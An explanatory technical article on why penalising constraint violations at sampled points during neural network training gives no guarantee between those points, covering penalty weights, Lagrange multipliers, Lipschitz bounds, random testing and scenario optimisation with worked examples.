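# Soft constraints in neural network training: why penalties on sampled points give no guarantee between them

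## What it means to penalise constraint violations on sampled points

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the outputs in a set of examples. In many applications the outputs must also obey a rule, whatever the examples contain. For instance, a motor command must stay below a physical limit, or a bank's estimate of default risk must not rise when an applicant's salary does. A common way to train for such a rule is to add a term to the loss, called a sampled penalty, that sums the violations at a finite set of inputs. This produces a soft constraint, meaning that training encourages the network to obey the rule but does not ensure that it will. A hard constraint holds at every input because the network's structure or a correction to its output guarantees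 it.

### A limit on a controller's output

Suppose a network controls an electric water heater. It takes sensor readings of the water temperature and flow rate, and outputs a heating power in kilowatts. The wiring can carry at most 5 kW, so the output must not exceed 5 kW for any sensor readings.

"Any sensor reading" needs a precise meaning. Let the temperature range from 0 to 100 °C and the flow from 0 to 10 litres per minute. Every pair of values in that rectangle is an input x, and the rectangle is the input domain. Write f(x) for the network's output and define

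g(x) = 5 − f(x).

The constraint is then g(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the domain, and g(x) is the margin at x. An output of 4.2 kW leaves a margin of 0.8, while an output of 5.3 kW gives g(x) = −0.3, a violation of 0.3. Other rules fit the same form with a different g. If the output must rise with the input, g is the slope of the network. If the network must be convex (curving upwards in every direction), g is the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives.

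The training examples might be 1,000 sensor readings, each with the power that an experienced operator chose. The data loss is the average squared difference between the operator's choice and the network's output. Nothing in it refers to the 5 kW limit. The sampled penalty supplies the missing term:

loss = data loss + ρ · average of max(0, ε − g(xᵢ))ᵖ

The average is over n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the domain, called the constraint points. They need no recorded answer from the operator, because g depends only on the network, so the designer can place them anywhere in the domain. The weight ρ sets how much violations count relative to the data loss, ε is the margin below which the penalty starts, and the exponent p is usually 1 (a linear penalty) or 2 (a quadratic one). Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) use this loss, up to a constant factor, in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*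 and describe the penalty method as the de facto default for constraints in deep learning.

### One training step

Each training step uses a set of constraint points, which some designers fix in advance as a grid and others draw afresh every time. The software evaluates g at each point, computes the gradient of the whole loss (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. The table shows the penalty's contribution to one such step for the heater, with four constraint points, ρ = 10 and ε = 0.1. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies the gradient of the output at each point.

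| Point | Output (kW) | g(x) | max(0, ε − g(x)) | Factor, p = 1 | Factor, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 5.30 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step lowers the output at B and C, unless the data loss there offsets the penalty. The penalty pushes equally on both points when p = 1, although the violation at C is far larger, and eight times as hard on C when p = 2. Points A and D contribute nothing to the penalty. Once every constraint point has a margin of at least ε, the penalty and its gradient are zero, so only the data loss moves the parameters. Those updates can carry an output back over the limit, and the penalty acts again only after the margin at some constraint point falls below ε. Wiedemann and colleagues call this pattern constraint drift.

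The network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so the step also changes the output at every other sensor reading. The loss does not measure those changes, so a penalty of zero at the constraint points puts no limit on g anywhere else.

### Choosing p, ρ and ε

The penalty may leave a small violation even at the constraint points. Whether it does depends on p and ρ, and a one-variable problem shows why. Nocedal and Wright (2006), in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on numerical optimisation, consider minimising a number z subject to z ≥ 1, which has the solution z = 1.

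With a linear penalty, the function to minimise is z + ρ · max(0, 1 − z). When z is below 1, lowering it by one unit reduces the first term by 1 and increases the penalty by ρ. If ρ is greater than 1, the minimum is therefore at z = 1. If ρ is less than 1, there is no minimum, because the function keeps decreasing as z falls. A linear penalty can thus be exact, meaning that raising the weight beyond a finite threshold does not change the solution.

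With a quadratic penalty, the function is z + ρ · max(0, 1 − z)². Squaring makes the penalty for a very small violation even smaller, so a slight violation always lowers the function's value. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at z = 1 − 1/(2ρ). A weight of 10 therefore leaves a violation of 0.05, and a weight of 1,000 leaves 0.0005. The violation approaches zero as ρ grows, but is never zero for a finite ρ.

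The threshold of 1 in the linear case is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed slightly. For many constraints, Nocedal and Wright state that, under standard conditions, a solution of the constrained problem is a local minimum of the linearly penalised one whenever the weight exceeds the largest multiplier. Their penalty sums the violations, whereas the loss above averages them over n constraint points. Each point therefore has weight ρ/n, so ρ must exceed n times the largest multiplier. The multipliers are unknown before training, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find this local minimum.

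Exactness makes optimisation harder. The gradient of a linear penalty does not shrink with the violation, so fixed-size steps tend to jump back and forth across the limit. A quadratic penalty is smoother, but a large ρ makes the loss very steep in some directions and shallow in others, which slows gradient methods. The textbook remedy is to start with a modest weight and raise it in stages, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 when each stage is hard to solve and 10 when it is easy. Wiedemann and colleagues use p = 1 in their experiments and raise ρ during training, up to a cap, by a rule based on the largest violation on the constraint points.

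Setting the penalty weight too high can also make training fail. In *Neural network optimization under PDE constraints*, Jergensen trained a small network to reproduce sine waves, with a penalty for violating the differential equation that sine waves satisfy. The network learned to output zero everywhere, which satisfies the equation exactly but doesn't fit the data. Jergensen attributed the failure to an excessive penalty weight.

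The remaining setting, ε, can offset the shortfall of a quadratic penalty. If the penalty in the one-variable problem starts at 1 + ε instead of 1, the minimum moves to 1 + ε − 1/(2ρ). With ρ = 10, an ε of 0.05 puts the minimum exactly on the limit. A smaller ε leaves a violation, and a larger one makes z larger than necessary. In practice ε is often tiny. Wiedemann and colleagues set it to one millionth, which is enough to separate "just satisfied" from "just violated" but too small to offset a sizeable error.

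### Letting the weights adjust themselves

Since the right weight depends on multipliers that nobody knows in advance, an alternative is to estimate the multipliers during training. Each constraint point xᵢ gets its own weight λᵢ in place of the common ρ, and the penalty becomes the average of λᵢ · (ε − g(xᵢ)). After each step the software updates the weights by

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η · (ε − g(xᵢ))),

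where η is a step size. For point C in the table, with a shortfall of 0.4 and η = 0.5, the first update raises the multiplier by 0.2. Later updates raise it by less as the shortfall shrinks, and the rise stops once the margin at C reaches ε. For point D, which has 0.9 more margin than it needs, the first update lowers the multiplier by 0.45, or to zero if it was already smaller than that. The parameters descend on the loss while the multipliers ascend.

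Platt and Barr brought this scheme to neural networks in 1987, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*. They compared a penalty to a rubber band that pulls the network towards the permitted region. Other forces also pull on the network, so a penalty of any finite strength does not meet the constraint exactly. Weak penalties left constraints unmet, while strong ones met them quickly but trapped the system in poor solutions. Multipliers avoid this problem because they keep growing for as long as any violation remains. They can also overshoot and oscillate, so Platt and Barr added a moderate quadratic penalty to damp the oscillation. This combination is now called the augmented Lagrangian method.

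In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that methods of this family should replace fixed weights wherever a requirement must be met. They specifically criticise penalties that add the constraint function itself, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. For the heater, such a penalty would add a multiple of the average output, which would keep lowering the power even where it is already far below 5 kW.

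Such a sum can miss the right answer whatever the constant. Suppose we want to minimise cos z for z between 0 and π/2, subject to sin z ≤ 0.5. The solution is z = π/6. If the loss is cos z + c · sin z, every c below 1 gives z = π/2, where the sine is twice its limit, and every c above 1 gives z = 0, where the sine is well below its limit and the cosine is at its maximum. No value of c gives π/6. A multiplier method finds it, provided the updates are damped.

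Even when a workable constant exists, finding it takes a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to bring the share of active parameters in an image classifier to within one percentage point of a 50% target. In another test, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 constants they tried gave exactly 70%, and the nearest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Multipliers reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%. The researchers concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable constant. They also argue that stated limits improve accountability, because relaxing one is visible, whereas lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can look like routine tuning.

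Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations alone from their critique, so it applies only partly to the sampled penalty. Their own example supports the exemption. If the added term is ρ · max(0, sin z − 0.5), the minimum lies at exactly π/6 for every ρ above about 1.73. The weight still needs tuning, but this is easier because a linear penalty needs a weight above some threshold, not one particular value. The accountability argument also applies only partly, since the 5 kW limit remains written into the loss, but a low ρ can still weaken it unnoticed.

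More importantly, the dispute is about how to weight each measured violation, and it doesn't address inputs where violations aren't measured. The constraints in those experiments are single averages, over a network's parameters or over 400 data points, not conditions at every point of a continuous domain. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data, and add that penalties do no better. For the heater, multipliers can bring the output under 5 kW at all n constraint points more reliably than a badly chosen ρ, but they don't guarantee that it stays under 5 kW at the sensor readings in between.

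### Why the method is the default, and what it costs

A penalty on sampled points is easy to add to training. The designer needs only a measure of violation that the training software can differentiate, and almost any rule about outputs or slopes provides one. The network can have any architecture, and the only change to the training loop is one more term in the loss. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, call the approach fast and easy to implement, but note that it gives no safety guarantee beyond the training samples.

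At each step, the penalty adds the computation of evaluating g and its gradient at the constraint points. Published timings vary with the number of those points and with how much computation the penalty can share with the data loss.

| Experiment | No constraint | Fixed penalty | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann and colleagues, increasing function, standard network | 22.8 s | 32.4 s | 29.4 s |
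| Same task, network with sine activations | 7.3 s | 17.4 s | 48.3 s |
| Ramirez and colleagues, average probability | – | 5.40 s | 5.68 s |
| Same authors, share of active parameters | – | 8.17 min | 8.30 min |

In the first two rows, the penalty lengthens training by 42% and by a factor of 2.4. Both runs evaluate the slope of the network at 200 constraint points while fitting only 100 data points, so the constraint accounts for much of the computation. Jergensen found no statistically significant difference in time per step with and without a penalty, probably because the network had about 600 parameters and the penalty used the same inputs as the data loss. In the same tests, a constrained alternative took about twice as long per step, and a stricter version took orders of magnitude longer. When Ramirez and colleagues replaced fixed weights with multipliers, their runs took 5.2% and 1.6%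 longer. They updated one multiplier, whereas Wiedemann and colleagues updated one for each of the 200 grid points.

### From hints to safety limits

The idea of turning a rule into an error on sampled inputs goes back at least to the early 1990s. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) used the word "hint" for any known property of the function that a network is to learn. The method generates examples of each hint and measures the network's error on them. For an odd function, whose values at x and −x sum to zero, an example is a pair of inputs x and −x, and the error is the square of the sum of the two outputs. If the value at some input must lie in a known interval, the error is zero inside the interval, much as in the heater's penalty. Averaging the error over the sampled examples estimates how badly the network breaks each hint, and the loss is a weighted sum of these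 averages. Abu-Mostafa also proposed training next on whichever hint currently has the largest error, which is similar to later methods that adjust the weights during training.

In *Monotonicity Hints* (1996), Sill and Abu-Mostafa applied this method to credit card applications and to a medical data set on drinking and blood tests. For each input variable, they generated 500 pairs of inputs between which the output should rise, and penalised the square of any drop. They gave the penalty a weight of 5,000, a high value chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". On pairs not used in training, the average error fell from 0.005115 to 0.000020 for the credit data and from 0.004967 to 0.000002 for the medical data. By this measure, the violations became hundreds or thousands of times smaller but did not reach zero.

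That was enough for their purpose, which was to use the hint to make better predictions from few and noisy examples. The error rate on unseen credit applications fell from 24.6% to 21.8%, and they recommended hints even for functions that are only roughly monotonic. The heater's limit is a different sort of rule, because a penalty that removes 99% of the violations improves the controller, but the remaining 1% can still overheat the wiring.

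### Three kinds of evidence

After training the heater's network, an engineer can test it on samples, prove a bound, or point to its construction to support the claim that it stays within the limit.

To test the network, we evaluate g at many inputs, preferably not the constraint points that training has already corrected. The largest violation found is the sampled maximum violation. The worst-case violation over the whole domain is at least that large and may be larger. A single violation proves that the network breaks the constraint, but finding none, however many points we test, does not prove that the constraint holds everywhere. Wiedemann and colleagues test on up to ten million points. With five inputs, a regular grid of that size has about 25 points along each axis.

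A verified bound is a proved upper limit on the worst violation. If tests find a violation of 0.02 kW and a verifier proves that none exceeds 0.3 kW, the worst violation lies between the two. A verified bound of zero means that the constraint holds everywhere. Software computes such bounds from whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Chung and Kousik calculate a network's exact reachable set, which is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs, and check whether that set touches an unsafe region. For the heater, the unsafe region would be every output above 5 kW. They also turn the overlap into a loss, so that training can move the entire reachable set out of the unsafe region. Their method covers networks built from rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. One training step took 0.003 seconds for a network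 with 10 such units and almost 12 seconds for one with 240. The 200-point penalty of Wiedemann and colleagues took about 0.003 seconds per step on a different machine and task.

A network that satisfies a constraint by construction doesn't need to be checked for violations. If the last operation in the heater's network maps any number into the range between 0 and 5 kW, no sensor reading can produce an output of 6 kW, however training went. This works because the limit is simple. Wiedemann and colleagues note that designs which satisfy a rule by construction exist mainly for elementary cases, such as increasing or convex functions, and can make the network harder to fit to the data. They still recommend such a design as the default wherever one is available and suits the task. Abu-Mostafa took a similar view in 1992 and offered hints for cases where the rule could not be built in directly.

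## Why satisfied samples do not bound the inputs between them

A network with one input is enough to show how far an output can stray between constraint points. Let x run from 0 to 1, and let the rule be f(x) ≤ 1, so g(x) = 1 − f(x). The constraint points are the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Suppose training has produced the constant output f(x) = 0.5, which has a margin of 0.5 everywhere.

### A bump that eleven points miss

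Now add three rectified linear units to the network. Write r(z) = max(0, z) for the output of such a unit. The new network computes

f(x) = 0.5 + (1000/3) · [r(x − 0.42) − 2 · r(x − 0.45) + r(x − 0.48)].

All three units output zero below x = 0.42, so f stays at 0.5. The first unit becomes active at 0.42, and f rises with a slope of about 333 until it reaches 10.5 at x = 0.45. The second unit then becomes active with twice the first unit's weight and the opposite sign, so f falls at the same rate and returns to 0.5 at x = 0.48. The third unit then cancels the remaining slope, and f stays at 0.5 up to x = 1.

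The nearest constraint points, 0.4 and 0.5, lie outside the bump. The margin is still 0.5 at all eleven points, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. Increasing ρ has no effect because it multiplies zero, and Lagrange multipliers would also fall to zero. The sampled maximum violation is zero, while the worst-case violation is 9.5. Multiplying the factor 1000/3 by a thousand would raise the peak to about 10,000 without changing the penalty.

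Random points do better than this grid if the bump is wide. The output exceeds 1 between 0.4215 and 0.4785, which is 5.7% of the interval, so n points drawn independently and uniformly at random all miss that stretch with probability 0.943ⁿ. A much narrower bump of the same height, with a slope of 190,000, exceeds 1 on only 0.01% of the interval, and n random points all miss that stretch with probability 0.9999ⁿ.

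| Fresh random points | Chance of missing the wide bump (5.7%) | Chance of missing the narrow bump (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% |
| 30,000 | practically zero | 5% |

Both bumps exceed the limit by 9.5. If training draws 200 new points at every step, at least one point lands on the wide bump at practically every step, but on the narrow bump at only about one step in fifty.

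### A margin and a slope limit close the gap

Both bumps need steep sides, so a limit on steepness would rule them out. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose this is true of g, and suppose that every input x has some constraint point xᵢ within a distance δ. Then

g(x) ≥ g(xᵢ) − Lδ.

If the margin at every constraint point is at least Lδ, the right-hand side is never negative, and the constraint holds at every input. The designer can set ε to Lδ in the penalty and check after training that every point has reached that margin.

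With eleven points on the interval, no input is more than 0.05 from a constraint point, so a margin of 0.5 is enough for any L up to 10. A smaller margin would not be enough for L = 10, because an output that is 0.5 at x = 0.4 and rises with slope 10 reaches the limit at x = 0.45. For a slope of 333, the same margin would require 334 points. The ε of one millionth that Wiedemann and colleagues used would require about five million points on this interval with L = 10.

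The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With L = 10 and a margin of 0.1, δ is 0.01, so each point covers a length of 0.02 and 50 points cover the unit interval. The unit square needs 50 along each axis, or 2,500 in all. Five inputs need 50⁵ points, about 3 × 10⁸, and ten need about 10¹⁷. At a million evaluations per second, the check would take about five minutes with five inputs and about 3,000 years with ten. For d inputs and a margin m, the count is (L/2m)ᵈ, so halving the margin with five inputs multiplies the work by 32.

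These figures measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, and L must use the same measure. With straight-line distance, the corners of a grid cell are farther from its centre, and the five-input grid needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ points. Arranging the points differently doesn't avoid the growth as inputs are added, because each point covers only a cube of side 0.02 and the cubes must cover the whole domain. If they miss an input, some function with L = 10 has a margin of 0.1 at every constraint point and still breaks the rule at that input.

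L limits how fast g can change, and g is not necessarily the network's output. If the rule is that the output must rise, g is the output's slope. The slope of a network of rectified linear units jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so it generally has no finite L, and no grid, however fine, can guarantee this rule in this way.

### Why Lipschitz bounds for trained networks are loose

The covering argument depends on having a good value for L, which cannot be read directly off a trained network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of estimation methods, notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard in general. This means that no known method can do it in a manageable time for every large network.

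L is the steepest slope anywhere in the domain. As *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, the steepest slope found at a sample of inputs gives only a lower bound on L. The bump network, for example, has a slope of zero at all eleven constraint points but a true L of 333. A guarantee needs an upper bound on L, so a sampled slope cannot guarantee how the network behaves between the samples.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound that is also easy to compute. For a layer of weights, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. In the bump network, the first layer has three weights of 1, so its constant is √3, and the output layer's constant is (1000/3) · √6. The units contribute a factor of 1. The product is 1,414, about four times the true value.

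The product is too large because it is calculated as if every layer stretched its input as far as it can and no units cancelled one another. If we add a second bump of the same shape with the opposite sign, the output is constant again and the true L is zero, but the product rises to 2,828. For larger networks, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the product was too large by a factor of 100 in one case and more than 10²⁰ in another. Even a factor of 100 is impractical with five inputs, because it requires 100 times as many points along each axis and 10¹⁰ times as many in total.

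Examining one region of the domain at a time gives tighter bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the values that can reach each unit when the input stays inside a given region. A rectified linear unit whose input is positive throughout the region has a slope of exactly 1 there, whereas over the whole domain its slope could be 0 or 1. Narrower ranges for the units give a smaller certified L. In the bump network, this shows that the output is flat from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 1, which leaves only the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5 to examine. The method requires a separate calculation for each region, and the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

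A designer can instead restrict the weights during training so that a computable upper bound on L stays below a chosen value. For eleven points and a margin of 0.5, that value would be 10. The network then could not fit data that rise faster than that.

### What clean random tests prove

An engineer who cannot cover the domain can still estimate how likely a violation is. Fix the trained network, and let V be the probability that it breaks the constraint at an input drawn from a stated distribution. The probability that N independent draws show no violation is (1 − V)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−VN). If V were greater than ln(1/β)/N, a clean test would therefore have a probability below β. So after N clean draws the engineer can state, with confidence 1 − β, that

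V ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

For N = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.0003. The 95% refers to the test procedure, which passes a network with V above this bound at most one time in twenty. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or L. Random testing therefore takes far less computation than covering the domain, but it supports a weaker claim.

Suppose the water heater's controller reads its sensors once a second and the readings follow the tested distribution. With a violation probability of 0.0003, the output would exceed 5 kW at about 26 readings a day on average. To lower the bound to one a day, the engineer would need about 260,000 test points with no violations.

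The bound also limits only how often the network breaks the rule, not by how much. The narrow bump has V = 0.0001, well within the bound of 0.0003, yet it overshoots by 9.5. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* treats the probability and size of a violation separately and derives a bound on the size for sampled convex problems.

A Lipschitz constant also links the size of a violation to the volume of the region where the rule is broken. If g has Lipschitz constant L and the network breaks the rule by M at some input, it must also break it at every input closer than M/L. For uniformly distributed inputs in the unit cube, that region has a volume of at least (M/L)ᵈ, even if the worst input is in a corner. Hence M is at most L · V^(1/d), where V is the total volume of the violating region. With L = 10 and V = 0.0003, the worst violation is at most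 0.003 in one dimension, but in five dimensions the bound is about 2. So a clean test of 10,000 points does little to limit the possible size of a violation in five dimensions, even when L is known.

Averages are even less informative. The average violation of the narrow bump over the interval is about 0.0005, which looks negligible in a training log. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) points out more generally that a constraint on an average limits neither how often violations occur nor how large they are at individual inputs. It adds that several constraints can each hold on average even when there is no region where they all hold.

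Finally, V depends on the distribution of the inputs. The wide bump has V = 5.7% when x is uniform on the whole interval. If the system later operates only between 0.42 and 0.48, V rises to 95% without any change to the network. If no input becomes more than r times as likely as it was in the test, V grows by at most a factor of r. For example, a cold winter that makes some readings twenty times as frequent could raise V from 0.0003 to as much as 0.006. No such r exists when an attacker or an optimiser searches for inputs with high outputs, because the search can return to the same narrow region every time.

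### Points that training has already used

The calculation above holds only if the engineer fixes the network before drawing the test points. Constraint points from training don't meet this condition, because training adjusted the network until it satisfied the constraint at those points. If the network's output has a bump in each of the ten gaps between the eleven points, each as wide as its gap, the output is still 0.5 at every constraint point but exceeds 1 on 95% of the interval. The same construction works for any number of randomly drawn training points if the network has enough units. Boero and colleagues describe the underlying problem as one of selection. For any given sample, some networks may do much better on it than elsewhere, and a method that chooses a network by its results on that sample may choose one of them.

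Drawing new points at every step only partly solves this. Each step's points are a fresh test of the network before the update, but the update then changes the network. Retraining and retesting until a test finds no violations also weakens the conclusion, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. For up to K attempts with N new points each, the bound becomes ln(K/β)/N. With 100 attempts and 10,000 points each, that is 0.00076 instead of 0.0003.

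Learning theory allows conclusions from the training points themselves, but only with assumptions about the functions that the network can represent. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) define learning under constraints as finding, with high probability, a function that has nearly the lowest possible loss and approximately satisfies the constraints. For a constraint on an average, the average may exceed its limit by a small tolerance τ. For a constraint on individual inputs, the function must satisfy it exactly on a set of inputs with probability at least 1 − τ. A function can therefore meet this definition and still violate the constraint by any amount the loss allows on the remaining inputs, which have probability at most τ.

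Their theorem puts the required number of samples at a constant times

(h + ln(1/β)) / τ²,

where h is the VC dimension of the class of functions. Roughly, this is the largest number of inputs that the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. For a class with h = 1,000, a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives ten million samples, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If the network is already fixed, 300 clean fresh points support the same 1%.

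The theorem assumes bounded losses, a finite VC dimension and independent samples. It also assumes that the learner solves the sampled problem by finding the function with the lowest data loss among all functions that satisfy every sampled constraint. Training a network by gradient descent with a penalty doesn't guarantee that. Chamon and Ribeiro stress that classical learning theory, applied to a loss with a penalty, covers the total loss. This total can be nearly the same on new inputs as on the training inputs even when the network violates the requirement that the penalty represents.

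Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, showed that the part of this result about the loss can fail when the constraints are averages. In their example there are two candidate models, and the better one lies exactly on the limit of two constraints. Random variation in the sample pushes it over one limit or the other almost every time, even with more data, so solving the sampled problem gives the worse model, with a loss of 1/8 instead of 1/16.

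Their own theorem uses Lagrange multipliers and assumes that the losses are Lipschitz in the model's output and that sample averages approach the true averages for all models in the class at once. The class must also be rich enough to approximate mixtures of its members, and some model must satisfy the constraints with a margin. At least one minimiser of the resulting weighted loss then meets each average constraint up to an error that typically shrinks like 1/√N. The theorem doesn't show that gradient training will find that minimiser, or that the constraints hold at individual inputs.

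One of Boero and colleagues' examples, with a constraint on individual inputs, shows that violations can become rare much faster than they become small. The task is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible, subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. Since x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is θ = 0. A learner that has only N samples picks the smallest x among them. Inputs below that value violate the constraint, and the probability of drawing one is of the order of 1/N whatever the distribution. The largest violation is the smallest sampled x, which is also about 1/N if x is uniform but can shrink as slowly as 1/ln N if small values of x are very rare. For instance, if the probability of drawing a value below x is e^(1 − 1/x), the median of the largest violation is about 0.12 with a thousand samples and still 0.066 with a million.

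To rule out such cases, Boero and colleagues assume in their general theorem that the ideal Lagrange multipliers are bounded, which means that every region that strongly influences the solution has a large enough chance of being sampled. Where the assumption fails, they cap the multipliers, which allows violations at a few inputs for a fixed penalty. For neural networks they still prove only that the probability of a violation becomes small as the sample grows.

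Another experiment applied the method to a network that predicts whether a given team of AI agents will solve a programming task, with an upper limit on the prediction loss for every training example. The largest test losses were much smaller than after ordinary training, and nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5, but a few were still above it. With capped multipliers, accuracy rose by 10.0% on the source of tasks with few training examples and fell by 0.7% on the other.

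### When training points can also serve as the test

A different line of work obtains much smaller sample sizes by counting how many of the samples actually determine the solution. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, consider an optimisation problem with d variables and infinitely many constraints. They draw N of the constraints at random and solve the problem with those alone, a method known as the scenario approach. If the problem is convex, at most d of the sampled constraints hold the solution in place, in the sense that removing one of them changes the solution. The others had no influence on it, so they come close to being a fresh test. The probability that V exceeds a level v is at most

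Σ (N choose i) · vⁱ · (1 − v)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

When d = 1 this is (1 − v)ᴺ, the same as for a fresh test.

In one example, the solver finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. Three variables describe the strip, and with 99.999% confidence it contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from. A problem with ten variables needs 2,942 points for the same guarantee, whereas testing a fixed solution on fresh points takes about 1,150. Using the same points to find and certify a solution therefore requires fairly few extra points when the problem is convex and has few variables.

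The theorem assumes independent samples, a feasible problem and a rule for choosing one solution if there are several. Those conditions are often easy to meet, but a neural network does not meet the convexity requirement and usually has a very large number of parameters, d. Once d reaches the number of sampled constraints, the bound is practically 1 and therefore useless, and it is weak well before that.

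*Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) removes the need for convexity. Its bound on V depends on k, the size of the smallest group of samples that would by itself lead to the same solution. The bound is somewhat larger than k/N, so if reproducing the solution takes 1,000 out of 10,000 samples, the bound is a little over 10%. In 500 simulated runs of a small non-convex problem with 400 samples each, k ranged from 1 to 9 and V was below the bound every time. Garatti and Campi also warn that a solution that satisfies every sample may still fail on a set of large probability. They construct a problem with two samples in which, half the time, the solution satisfies both and violates every other constraint.

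Their theorem requires that the order of the samples not affect the solution, that adding a sample the solution already satisfies leave it unchanged, and that adding one it violates change it. An exact optimiser meets these conditions, but ordinary gradient training generally doesn't, because an extra point can alter the averages and the order of the updates, and with them the final parameters. Finding k is another obstacle. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that it may take removing samples one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal, which for a network means a new training run each time.

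Pick-To-Learn avoids that search by changing how training data is selected. According to *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), the procedure starts with an initial model and tests it on the whole data set. The example with the largest loss moves into a small training set, the model trains on that set, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no errors on the remaining examples. The model never trains directly on those remaining examples, and the size of the small set takes the place of k. According to *Learning by Compression* (2026), the ratio of that size to N, plus a margin, gives an upper estimate of the risk at a chosen confidence level. The same loop could select constraint points by violation instead of loss, but it would still bound only the probability of a violation, and it would require many rounds of training.

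### Whether trained networks are smooth anyway

A practitioner may object that nobody builds bumps into a network on purpose, and that trained networks are usually smooth. This objection is partly right. Wiedemann and colleagues refer to the low-frequency bias of plain networks, which is their tendency towards slowly varying functions. The loss in the first example also does not reward a bump, and gradient training that starts from small weights would have to adjust three units together to produce one.

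Fitting the data can produce such a bump. Suppose there are 21 recorded examples, spaced 0.05 apart from x = 0 to x = 1, all with the value 0.5 except for a faulty record of 10.5 at x = 0.45. A constant output of 0.5 has a data loss of 100/21, or about 4.8. The network with the wide bump passes through every example and has a data loss of zero. The sampled penalty is zero in both cases, so the network with the bump has the lower total loss. Adding a constraint point at x = 0.45 would expose this bump, and it is sensible to place constraint points wherever there are data. But a network that follows a steep trend can still overshoot between those points.

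Designers often encourage smoothness by adding a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. The network can produce the bump with a sum of 2,667 if the weights are spread evenly between the two layers. With a coefficient of 0.0001, this adds 0.27 to the loss, while the bump reduces the rest of the loss by 4.8. The coefficient would have to exceed about 0.0018 for the penalty to outweigh that reduction, and the right value depends on the data.

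The tendency towards smoothness also depends on the type of network. Wiedemann and colleagues found that networks with sine activations, which fit fast variation more easily, violated the constraint between fixed constraint points after the penalty had vanished. For penalties on differential equations, Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) prove in *On the convergence of PINNs* that training can overfit through networks whose derivatives grow without limit, and that a suitable penalty on the weights prevents this.

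Small weights can give an actual bound if someone measures them after training. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units, L is at most half the sum of the squared weights. Certifying f(x) ≤ 1 with eleven points and a margin of 0.5 would require that sum to be at most 20.

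## Fitting increasing and convex functions, and option price surfaces

Wiedemann and colleagues measured how far penalised networks violate their constraints, starting with a one-input task. A network must fit 100 noisy observations of a function between x = −1 and x = 1 without ever decreasing, so g(x) is the network's slope. The function itself rises from about 0 to 4.13, falls to 3.87 across the middle third of the interval, and then rises to 6.93. Fitting the data in the middle third would therefore take a slope of about −0.4, but the constraint requires at least 0.

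The network has four layers of 16 softplus units, which are smooth versions of rectified linear units. A linear penalty acts on the slope at 200 fixed points about 0.01 apart. After 10,000 training steps, the researchers computed the slope at 10,000 test points. They repeated this with 100 random seeds, and the table gives the averages. The fit error is the mean absolute difference from the noisy observations.

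| Method | Runs with no violation | Test points in violation | Sampled maximum violation | Fit error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 24% | 1.2 | 0.078 | 22.8 |
| Linear penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.60% | 0.00032 | 0.092 | 32.4 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 2 of 100 | 2.0% | 0.0017 | 0.091 | 29.4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 of 100 | 0.48% | 0.00023 | 0.093 | 32.9 |
| Slack network | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 44.7 |
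| Always-increasing architecture | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 | 27.6 |

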